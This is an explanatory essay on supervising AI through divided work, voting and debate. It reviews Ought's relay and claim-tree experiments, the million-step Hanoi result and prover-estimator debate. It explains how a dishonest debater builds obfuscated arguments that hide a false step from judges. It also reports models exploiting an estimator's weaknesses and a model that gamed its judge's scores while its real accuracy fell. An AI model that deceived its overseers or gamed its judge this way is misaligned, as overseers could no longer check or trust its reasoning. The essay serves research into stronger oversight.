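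Three agents talk for a while, and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each may approve any number of the three proposals, and the group picks at random among the most approved. If all three agents are well-meaning, the result is fine. If two are adversaries, the group will probably fail, but at ε = 1% this happens only about three times in 10,000. The important case is a single adversary, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would select the adversary's a third of the time, for a total failure rate of about ε, the same as one agent alone. The scheme therefore helps to the extent that well-meaning agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they can halve the adversary's share of wins, they halve the failure rate, and repeating the procedure can reduce it further.

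Computing something three times and taking the majority answer is an old engineering method. Christiano explains why it does not carry over directly to open-ended work. Working copies of a calculation agree because there is only one right answer, but a request for a transit plan has many acceptable answers. He imagines agents picking at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Three agents will nearly always give three different answers, so there will rarely be a majority. Unless the agents with good answers can find a way to agree, the chance of a bad result stays at 1% however many agents take part.

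Approval makes this easier, because a checker can recognise a good answer that it would never have written. Watts and Sokol (2026) tested this with language models in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model writes an answer, several checkers vote on it separately, and the writer starts again if too few approve. When a user insisted on a false solution to a maths problem, using six checkers reduced wrong answers from 62% to 15.6%. In a second test, a customer-service bot revealed a secret password in 3.2% of its accepted replies, down from 22%. These results cover only one problem and one attack, so they do little more than demonstrate the method. It works even with thousands of acceptable answers, as long as at least one of them wins more approval than every bad answer. Watts and Sokol admit that nobody can guarantee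 this when the number of possible answers is huge.

A sequence of decisions is harder to make by vote than a single one. Suppose three planners vote on the first line of a transit network, and each has a different complete network in mind. Choosing a line in effect commits them to the planner who proposed it, because only that planner knows how the rest of the network should fit. If that planner later fails, the other two cannot carry on. Christiano argues that the group must turn one member's private plan into a shared one that any of them could continue. Members of a decomposed team have to do this anyway, but it requires a plan that can be written down without losing anything essential.

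The members also need roughly equal abilities. A much cleverer adversary can propose something harmful in a way the others will not notice, or sway the choice between their proposals. Adding members can then make things worse, because three people are about three times as likely as one to include an adversary. Talking, voting and criticising also take time away from the work. Someone who has ten minutes for a piece and spends four judging other people's proposals has six left to work on it, so the answers become more reliable but lower in quality.

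This leads to a condition for the whole process to make progress. Say that one round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the agent's capability and multiplies its failure rate by *R*′. One round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by *R* and costs Δ in capability. Christiano's condition is

Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*.

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up to regain that unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round of amplification adds 10 points of capability and multiplies failures by ten, while a round of voting lowers capability by 2 points and halves failures. Four rounds of voting then cut failures sixteenfold and lower capability by 8 points, so the agent ends up 2 points more capable than it started and fails less often. If each round of voting lowered capability by 4 points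 instead, the agent would end up 6 points less capable than it started. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but far from certain. To apply it to a human team, someone would have to measure how much amplification and voting each change the team's capability and failure rate.

Adding more agents helps only if failure depends on which agent is drawn. If a question fools each member 90% of the time, a majority of three will get it wrong 97% of the time. A reader of Christiano's proposal raised this objection. Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, which is the problem of making the inputs that defeat an agent rarer or harder to find. Another vote on the same input repeats the conditions that caused the failure, so the team would have to change what its members see, for instance by dividing the question differently.

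### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much dividing a task and voting can achieve under the right conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Language models that tried to write out whole solutions rarely got past five or six disks.

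Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and has only one rival, the right one wins this race with probability

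1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If the chance *p* that a move is correct is 99.9%, a run without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces the risk of an error to about one in a billion per move, and to about one in a thousand for the entire puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

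They also tried to prevent shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so the system discarded very long answers and any in the wrong format. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. In an earlier test on 10,000 sampled moves, two separate runs had never failed on the same move. In the full run, move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. In sample answers for both wrong candidates, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but the whole solution would have been ruined if this misreading had been more common than the right answer on even one move.

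Nearly everything about this puzzle favours a decomposed team. The researchers supplied the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn and, on the turns in between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The position of all 20 disks fits in three short lists and contains everything the next worker needs. Each move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. Because the researchers knew every answer beforehand, they could measure the error rate and choose *k* before the full run. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test how well a plan is carried out, separately from the insight needed to find one.

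In a smaller experiment, models proposed how to divide the task themselves, voted on the proposals, and then voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, this system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got about 95% of six-digit problems right. That removes one of the favourable conditions, but long multiplication already has a good method for dividing up the work, which schoolchildren learn. A person who reads ten pages of a novel and has to decide what the coordinator might need has no such method, and three readers of the same pages would hardly ever write the same note.

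## What happened when programmers solved problems in ten-minute turns?

Between September and November 2018, Ought gave programmers mathematical puzzles without a ready-made plan for solving them. The first player received a puzzle, an empty document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes that player had to stop, and someone who had seen none of the work took over the notes and the code. The turns were to continue until somebody computed the right answer.

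The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems usually need both a mathematical idea and a short program. In a simple one, the solver counts the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a team had succeeded. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone, and expected a relay to be substantially slower.

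Players could read the whole problem and everything their predecessors had written, so a relay team is not strictly a decomposed team. In practice, the time limit kept them from taking in much of it. A player who needed all ten minutes to understand a hard problem could help only if an earlier player had set out a piece of work that made sense by itself.

The programmer who invented the game imagined that teams would keep a list of such pieces at the top of their notes. The first player might name three possible approaches. The next three players would each explore one and write down how promising it looked, and a fifth would read the summaries and choose. Ought did not require any method, because it wanted to see how people would divide the work when they did not have to use Mosaic's tree of questions.

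### Forty problems in 48 hours

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Most of the chains were too short to justify concluding that relay teams succeed 10% of the time. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem received 72 minutes of work. One person working alone might have needed that long. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and one chain of 41 took a seventh of all the turns, which left an average of about an hour for each of the other 39 problems.

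Ought's Mosaic groups had been at least twelve times as slow as one person. If relays were equally slow, a puzzle that takes one person 20 minutes would need at least four hours, or 24 turns, and at most a handful of chains can have been that long. Most of the 36 unsolved problems are therefore better described as unfinished. To measure reliability, Ought would have needed a rule for when an attempt counts as a failure, such as no right answer after 50 turns. Leaving out the short chains would not give a fair success rate either, because players solved one of the four solved problems in three turns.

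The relays produced one solution for every 12 hours of work, which is 8 to 36 times as long as Ought expected one person to need. This is a very rough measure of the slowdown, since it counts the hours spent on unfinished chains but not the progress made in them.

Most players also had little practice. Players averaged fewer than three turns each, and the typical player had even fewer because a small group did much of the work. Ought found that people tended to need several turns to get a feel for the game. New players tried to get as far as they could with the problem, when a small contribution and a clear handover would have helped the team more. Some of them could not have solved these puzzles alone, so a chain might fail because its players lacked the skill, whether or not the work was divided.

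Ought did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone, so it could not tell these causes apart. It concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than one person at puzzles of this kind.

### From three turns to 41

The quick success was *Problem 191*, Prize Strings. A school records each day whether a child is on time, late or absent. A child who is absent three days in a row, or late more than once, forfeits a prize. Over four days there are 81 possible records, of which 43 earn the prize. The players had to count the winning records for a longer period. They built on each other's work and had the answer after three turns.

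A program for this puzzle has to track unusually little information. To extend the count by a day, it needs only whether the child has already been late and how many days in a row the child has just missed. That gives six cases (two times three), which one player can explain to the next in a few sentences. Anyone who takes over the program can also test it against the four-day figure, 43. These features probably helped the team, though Ought did not compare this puzzle with ones that lack them.

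In Project Euler's *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009), players had to find the area that lies both inside a circle and under a bumpy curve, to eight decimal places. After 13 turns their answer was off by 0.00000001. The site rejected it, so it counts among the 36 unsolved problems. The site marks answers only as right or wrong, so the players could not tell from it how close they were. Another team of seven spent only about 70 minutes on a problem called Empty Chairs, and kept improving a mathematical solution without finishing it.

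The 41-player chain's failure is much harder to blame on a lack of time. Its players worked on Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, which asks how many pandigital step numbers there are below 10⁴⁰. A step number is one whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players spent nearly seven hours on the problem, over four times Ought's longest estimate for a solo programmer. They made substantial progress, but the program still had a one-line bug when the last player stopped.

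The program kept a row of ten marks to record which digits a number had used so far. The faulty line marked the first digit as unused, so the program would reject a number that contained all ten digits if its first digit never appeared again.

A small test could have exposed this. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, is both pandigital and a step number. If the rest of the program worked, it would have found none, because it would have treated the 9 as missing. A player could have worked out the right count by hand and compared it with the program's in one turn. Ought listed tests for separate parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed to help, and noted that players who inherit a stranger's code can't be confident it has no bugs.

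One wrong step can spoil a chain even if all the others are good, but in this chain many people also had a chance to repair the mistake. They failed to find it because each had only ten minutes to understand a large program, and adding more people did not give anyone more time with the code.

### Arriving in the middle

One participant said the game was much like returning to your own project after a break, when you must first work out what you were doing if you left no good notes on what to do next. On some problems, the participant quickly understood the puzzle and the solution so far. On others, the participant started with a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took all ten minutes.

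The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. One problem about prime numbers needed code that quickly checks whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug is much harder to hand over, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

The cost of catching up can be put in a simple formula. Suppose each turn lasts *T* minutes and a player spends *r* of them reading. Only *T* − *r* minutes go into new work, so the relay takes

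*T* / (*T* − *r*)

times as long as one person. With ten-minute turns, six minutes of reading make the relay 2.5 times as slow, and nine minutes make it ten times as slow. If reading takes all ten minutes, the team makes no progress however many players join. Longer turns would help a great deal, since nine minutes of reading in a 30-minute turn make the relay only about 1.4 times as slow. The formula leaves out the time players spend writing notes for their successors. It also treats *r* as fixed, although the notes tend to grow as a chain gets longer.

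The players found some ways to keep *r* down. They began to label their notes with square brackets and strike out old ones, so that newcomers could see what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some players spent their turns tidying the document and writing out clear next steps. Ought also thought it helpful to restate the problem more simply for the next player, and to mark which tasks were ready to start and which still needed to be more concrete. A reader of the results later suggested telling one player in every few to only organise the notes. At least one team had already written this idea in its document, but Ought did not test whether it could make an unsolvable problem solvable.

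The organiser of the games concluded that players should decide what a piece of work has to give back before they hand it to someone else, and that software should let them hide whatever the next player does not need. Hiding notes saves reading time, but players then have to guess what their successors will need, as the readers of the novel do. A player who saw only a summary of the step-number program would have been even less likely to notice the faulty line.

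### Forecasts and verdicts

Before anyone had played, an AI safety researcher predicted how the game would go. The example puzzle was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. The programmer who suggested it was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours. The researcher expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 turns. He pointed out that explaining an idea is difficult even between two copies of the same person, and harder between strangers. His rough model was that the team would never solve the puzzle unless one player was expert enough to solve it in a single turn. He added that this model was wrong because it left out clever strategies players might develop, but he thought these would take a long time to appear.

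He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, though he was quite unsure how much slower a relay would be. He thought the fifth player could plausibly ignore the earlier notes, work out the solution, and explain it so that later players could program it.

This forecast deserves some credit, because he made it in advance and the relays did prove difficult. But the experiment could not test the fifty-fold figure, because Ought's players worked for only 48 hours on all their problems together, less than a fifth of the time he expected the cubes puzzle alone to take. For problems of the length Ought used, he had predicted only that a relay was much more feasible.

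A sceptic of factored cognition later gave a harsher account, saying he had heard from a participant that "it sucked". By this account, players spent their turns catching up, repeated each other's work and found the shared notes mostly useless. Then one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. The sceptic thought this confirmed his argument from ordinary companies.

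Part of this account is well supported. The other participant also described losing turns to reading, and Ought acknowledged that the notes on several problems had become messy. But Ought's published results do not confirm that a lone expert produced the solutions. There were only four solutions, so "usually" can refer to very few cases, and in Prize Strings the players did build on each other's work. The sceptic also remembered turns of about five minutes, though he was unsure of this, and they lasted ten. He said that in the summer of 2019 he had heard Ought's experiment was still to come and expected it to fail. The relays had ended the previous November, so he may have been thinking of a different experiment, which makes his expectation less useful as a forecast of this one.

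The story of the lone expert, if true, affects how to count the four successes. A solution that one player finds from scratch in ten minutes shows that the team included a strong programmer, but it doesn't show whether the group can divide a problem. Anyone with the full record of notes and code could check the story by measuring how much of each final program came from earlier turns.

The researcher who made the forecast gave a different reason not to draw strong conclusions from the failures. He recalled, though he admitted his memory was shaky, that Ought deliberately tested the hardest cases to find out where factored cognition was most likely to break down. If he was right, poor results on these cases would be weak evidence about easier ones. His account may be true of Ought's programme as a whole, but it fits the relays less well. At the time, Ought described its first goal as getting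 people to reliably solve "simple" problems in pieces, and it chose puzzles that it thought one person could finish in an hour and a half at most.

The organiser thought the games had settled little about the larger scientific question, because the puzzles, the mix of players and the software could each have caused the difficulty. A cleaner test would give the same puzzles to practised teams and to similar programmers working alone, and would let every team continue to the same generous limit. Ought moved towards this at the end of 2018 by starting games with regular teams, whose members could discuss strategy in a chat. It then set the relay aside and used Mosaic for its 2019 experiments.

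## Can people judge an argument when each sees only one step?

A relay player who inherits a stranger's program has to understand it before adding anything useful. Judging one step of an argument seems easier, because the judge only has to decide whether a conclusion follows from the evidence given with it. If people could do this reliably without seeing the rest of the argument, a supervisor could use them to check an expert's conclusions in a field that neither the supervisor nor the judges knew.

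Ought tried this in 2019, and William Saunders and colleagues published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

### Claims about film reviews

In each trial, one person, called the expert, read the whole of a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The claim had to be at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, in a form Ought called a claim tree. The main claim was the root, several subclaims supported it, and short quotes from the review supported each subclaim.

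A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals to each step. These also had to be quotes, which could show, for instance, that a supporting quote meant something different in context.

The judges did not see the review. Some saw the root claim, its subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was. Ought also made two shorter versions of every tree. At depth 1, judges saw the root claim with quotes but no subclaims, and at depth 0 they saw only the root claim.

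At least four people judged each step, and Ought chose a percentile and a threshold to turn their answers into a verdict. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step passes only if the threshold is below 17.5%. Under the weakest-link rule, the team accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

### Ten true claims out of 24

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Participants gave 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees. Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. For each depth, it looked for the settings that gave the highest recall, the share of true claims accepted, while keeping precision above 80%.

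| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ought built 51 trees and says it analyzed only the 49 with enough judgments, but the counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. The difference is too small to matter here.

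At depth 2, the team gave the right verdict on 34 of 49 claims. A team that rejected every claim without reading it would have been right on 25. Guessing would score 34 or better in only about one in 200 experiments, but that estimate assumes Ought fixed the settings beforehand. Ought chose them after seeing the data, which can make results look much better than they are, as in the depth-0 row. Those judges had no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false they were right on only 20 of 51 claims. Their precision was still 100%, because under one setting they accepted just two claims, both of which happened to be true.

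Other settings gave lower accuracy at depth 2. Accuracy was 0.67 with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%, which is barely better than rejecting everything.

The best setting for depth 2 was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the lowest answer anyone gave. An average tree received about 32 judgments, and a single judge who put one step well below 23% could cause the whole claim to be rejected. This is much closer to giving every judge a veto than to taking a vote. It may have worked because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average answer was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert knew the claim to be false, so a single low answer could be more informative than the majority. But a veto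 gets stricter with every judge added, and some steps had more judges than others.

There is little sign that dividing the argument further helped. Compared with depth 1, the depth-2 team accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Some of its judges also had more to read, up to 600 characters compared with 400 at depth 1. Ought acknowledged that its results did not show a significant difference between the two depths. This is the most important comparison for factored cognition, because the hope is that more levels let a team handle harder questions.

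Ought's staff chose the claims, knowing the purpose of the experiment and with instructions to pick those that a depth-2 tree would support best. Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded the judgments of people who said another step had influenced them. The experiment gives some reason to think that judges with very little context can do better than chance on short arguments. To find out how much better, Ought would have needed to repeat the experiment on new claims with the settings fixed in advance.

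### A quote without its context

To see why the team went wrong, Ought looked at its errors under the setting with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the team accepted and twelve true ones that it rejected. (The accuracy it gives for this setting fits eight false claims better than nine.)

One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A person who reads only these lines will probably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties and makes this fairly clear elsewhere, for instance by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate.

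Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. Let *S* be the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text of the review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only *q* and gives the claim a 60% chance has reasoned correctly from the available evidence. Adding judges or choosing more careful ones would not remove this shared error.

The rebuttals should have supplied that context, but the rebutter had only 200 characters, could only quote the review, and had to counter an impression that the rest of the 5,000-character review dispelled gradually. In some other cases, a 300-character quote would have been enough. For the activists, a sentence in the rebutter's own words saying that one of them had finished college might have been enough. Ought proposed letting rebutters make their own claims, with supporting quotes and further rebuttals, but had not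 tried it.

Another false claim shows that a gap in an argument can be as hard to point out as a misleading quote. The claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics, and the rebutter could not point this out by quoting, because no single sentence in the review shows what the argument is missing.

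Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine cases. It also considered some steps too complex in eight of the nine. The pieces were short, but many still required a person to weigh fine points of wording, which is much of the difficulty of reading the whole review.

### Why true claims failed

Half of the twelve true claims that the team rejected rested on ambiguous or indirect evidence. In one case, a review praises a film about a woman called Ruth by describing what she endures. An old man at the nursing home where she works is a racist, a driver fills the air with smoke, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence reveals much about its quality, so an expert who has to prove the point with short quotes has almost nothing to use.

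Mistakes by the experts also contributed to eight of the twelve cases. Some experts chose claims whose truth was debatable, and some wrote subclaims more specific than their quotes supported.

The weakest-link rule makes such losses add up. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges pass each sound step 80% of the time, independently of the others, a sound tree passes with probability

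0.8⁴·² ≈ 0.39,

which is close to the 42% of true claims that the team accepted at its best setting. The multiplication of errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the depth-1 trees had only one step and the team accepted just 36% of true claims there, under a higher threshold.

Ought hoped to eventually use trees of depth 5 and check claims about whole collections of books. If every claim had about 3.2 subclaims, as in this experiment, a depth-5 tree would have roughly 150 steps. To accept even 42% of sound trees that size, the judges would have to pass each sound step about 99.4% of the time. Smaller steps might be easier to judge, and the team could be more lenient if an argument had several independent lines of support. But Ought's participants often disagreed widely about the same few lines of text, so they were far from that standard.

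### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a different difficulty with long arguments, which they found while testing debate on people. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of supervising AI systems. Two debaters defend opposite answers to a question. In each round they narrow the dispute to one claim within the argument, until it is simple enough for a judge to settle. The judge can then decide a huge argument by following a single path through it, as long as the honest debater knows where the other side's argument is wrong and steers the dispute there.

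The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

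They also changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could say something vague and decide later what it meant. If the debater were an AI, the other side could question a copy saved when the statement was made. For human debaters, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that point answers the questions instead. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

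None of these changes dealt with what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a few fatal errors that neither debater knows how to find. The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step to reject.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. Mathematicians can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no factors can choose a number *X* and argue that there are none below *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

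A second example, in formal logic, shows how to hide one error among as many steps as the debater likes. Suppose the debater wants to prove a false claim *F*. The debater picks an unrelated statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts

(1) *A*
(2) *A* ⇒ *F*.

The arrow means "implies", and logicians count an implication as true whenever its left side is false. Together the two claims prove *F*, so one of them must be wrong. If *A* is true, it is (2), and if *A* is false, it is (1). To defend (1), the debater picks another uncertain statement *B* and asserts

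(1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
(1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*.

If *A* is true, both of these are true. If *A* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on *B*. The debater splits (2) in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. Someone who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of checking the false one, and even then may not recognise it.

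A decomposed team could assign a judge to every step and reject the argument if any judge rejected a step. But if the judges wrongly rejected one sound step in 100, the team would accept an honest argument of the same length only about three times in 100,000. Allowing a few rejected steps would let the obfuscated argument through as well.

The debater chooses a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, is probably true if the answer is right, and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses this subclaim to support the answer, then defends it in the same way, with a further subclaim. After repeating this many times, the debater can usually assume enough false things to prove almost anything.

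Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such dishonest arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Honest arguments looked fairly similar. In the two honest arguments they partly wrote out, less than half the tree already contained around 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any finished claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

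This is good evidence that people can produce obfuscated arguments, but it does not measure how often these arguments succeed. In the discussion below the report, a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. The finding may also depend on the subject, because physics problems often involve a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters, while many everyday questions do not.

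Amplification faces a similar problem, even when everyone is honest. A coordinator may split a question into sub-questions that the helpers cannot answer. The resulting tree of sub-questions can look just like one that leads to the right answer, and people cannot always tell the two apart without unpacking the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano point out, as Ought's results also suggest, that an expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An experienced physicist may reject an approach because it feels likely to get messy, just as a reader of Ebert feels that a paragraph is favourable. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws.

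### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs roughly as follows:

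1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover divides the claim under discussion into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those, including how their errors go together.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right. The prover gains points if the new probabilities imply a change in that direction, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
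4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
5. At the end, a human judges one small claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's last probability was from that verdict.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that each part is 75% likely to be true and that one of them is certainly false, which is consistent with rejecting the main claim. If the prover picks a part at random and says that 75% is too low, the prover gains 0.25 points the three times in four that the part is true and loses 0.75 the one time in four that it is false, for an average gain of zero. Hiding the flaw no longer helps, because a prover who doesn't know where it is can't beat the estimator's probabilities.

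An honest prover can still win, but only with a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the main claim's answer has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were overturned, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, even if the errors are related.

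If an argument has 100 steps and needs every one, ρ is 100. A dishonest estimator could then reject a valid argument by giving each step a 99% chance of being true and saying that exactly one is false. Each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, so the prover would gain very little by exposing the errors. An honest estimator responds to an obfuscated argument in the same way.

The protocol therefore leads to the rejection of long arguments that depend on every step, whether they are honest or dishonest imitations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, because instability makes the method less useful but gives a dishonest prover no advantage. They suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, while debaters handle questions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It is still unclear how many important questions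 have stable arguments.

There are several other assumptions:

- The honest prover must be able to answer correctly every question that appears in the argument.
- The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The amount rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step can have only a few.
- The guarantee concerns average scores during training. It does not promise a correct verdict in any particular debate.
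- The final human judgment has to be right.

The proof shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so it cannot be run in practice. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors of the July 2026 version.

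The requirement about the final judgment is hard for human teams to meet, because someone must settle a small claim correctly with little context. Many of Ought's judges went wrong at this step. If all the judges wrongly think that a quote about "rich kids" refers to teenagers, a well-trained estimator learns to predict their mistake.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe an early attempt to train models this way, in which copies of a model with about one billion parameters acted as prover and estimator and argued about reading-comprehension questions. They report that the models consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning and either settled into useless strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, not merely to scale. However, a model this small may be unable to divide a long text into sensible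 claims, so the result is better evidence about the difficulty of the training than about the theorem.

### Summaries that repeat an early mistake

Errors can also move up a tree when nobody is trying to deceive. The book-summary project described earlier is a good example because people scored both its parts and its final results.

Wu and colleagues summarised books using GPT-3 models that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. An average book had about 200 sections, usually with three levels of summaries above them. The people who trained the model judged each summary only against the text it summarised. At the higher levels, that text consisted of other summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get full marks.

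The final test used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, which took over 12 hours on average. Each wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries and the other person's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average.

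The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues explain that the final score reflects the errors from every level. A team that checks only its pieces could therefore miss a poor result, since each piece can look good on its own.

One of the errors came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A worker at the next level has no reason to doubt a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel, and would probably consider it too important to leave out.

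Other information disappears because it never seems important enough to pass on. Wu and colleagues describe a resentment that builds through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary may omit one of the book's main themes even though no worker made an obvious mistake. Wu and colleagues also tested how well another model could answer questions about a story from its summaries. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, the model scored 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the set of summaries that had been condensed into it. Some of this difference arose because the set was longer.

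Judging also became harder higher up the tree. People agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training the model on every level of the tree worked no better than training it on just the first group of sections and the summary that combined them. Wu and colleagues thought that letting people consult the original text when the summaries were confusing might have helped, but they didn't try this because of the model's small context window and the extra work for the judges.

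These results come from 2021 models. Later models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer have to divide the reading. People still need ways to supervise work they cannot check as a whole, and much of the later research has trained models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that such training made the judge's verdicts more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment blog, used maths problems to compare debate with training a single model to score well with a judge. The single model's scores kept rising while its real accuracy peaked early, then fell. Debate could reduce this problem.

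Some of this work also bears on whether greater depth helps, a question Ought left open. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, experimenters generated many answers and kept those that a weak judge preferred, which sometimes favoured answers that merely suited the judge. Adding more rounds of debate reduced the effect. But *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The judges were language models that could follow a whole debate, so it is still unknown how capable people would need to be when each sees only one step.

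## How well do paid crowds build a whole from small pieces?

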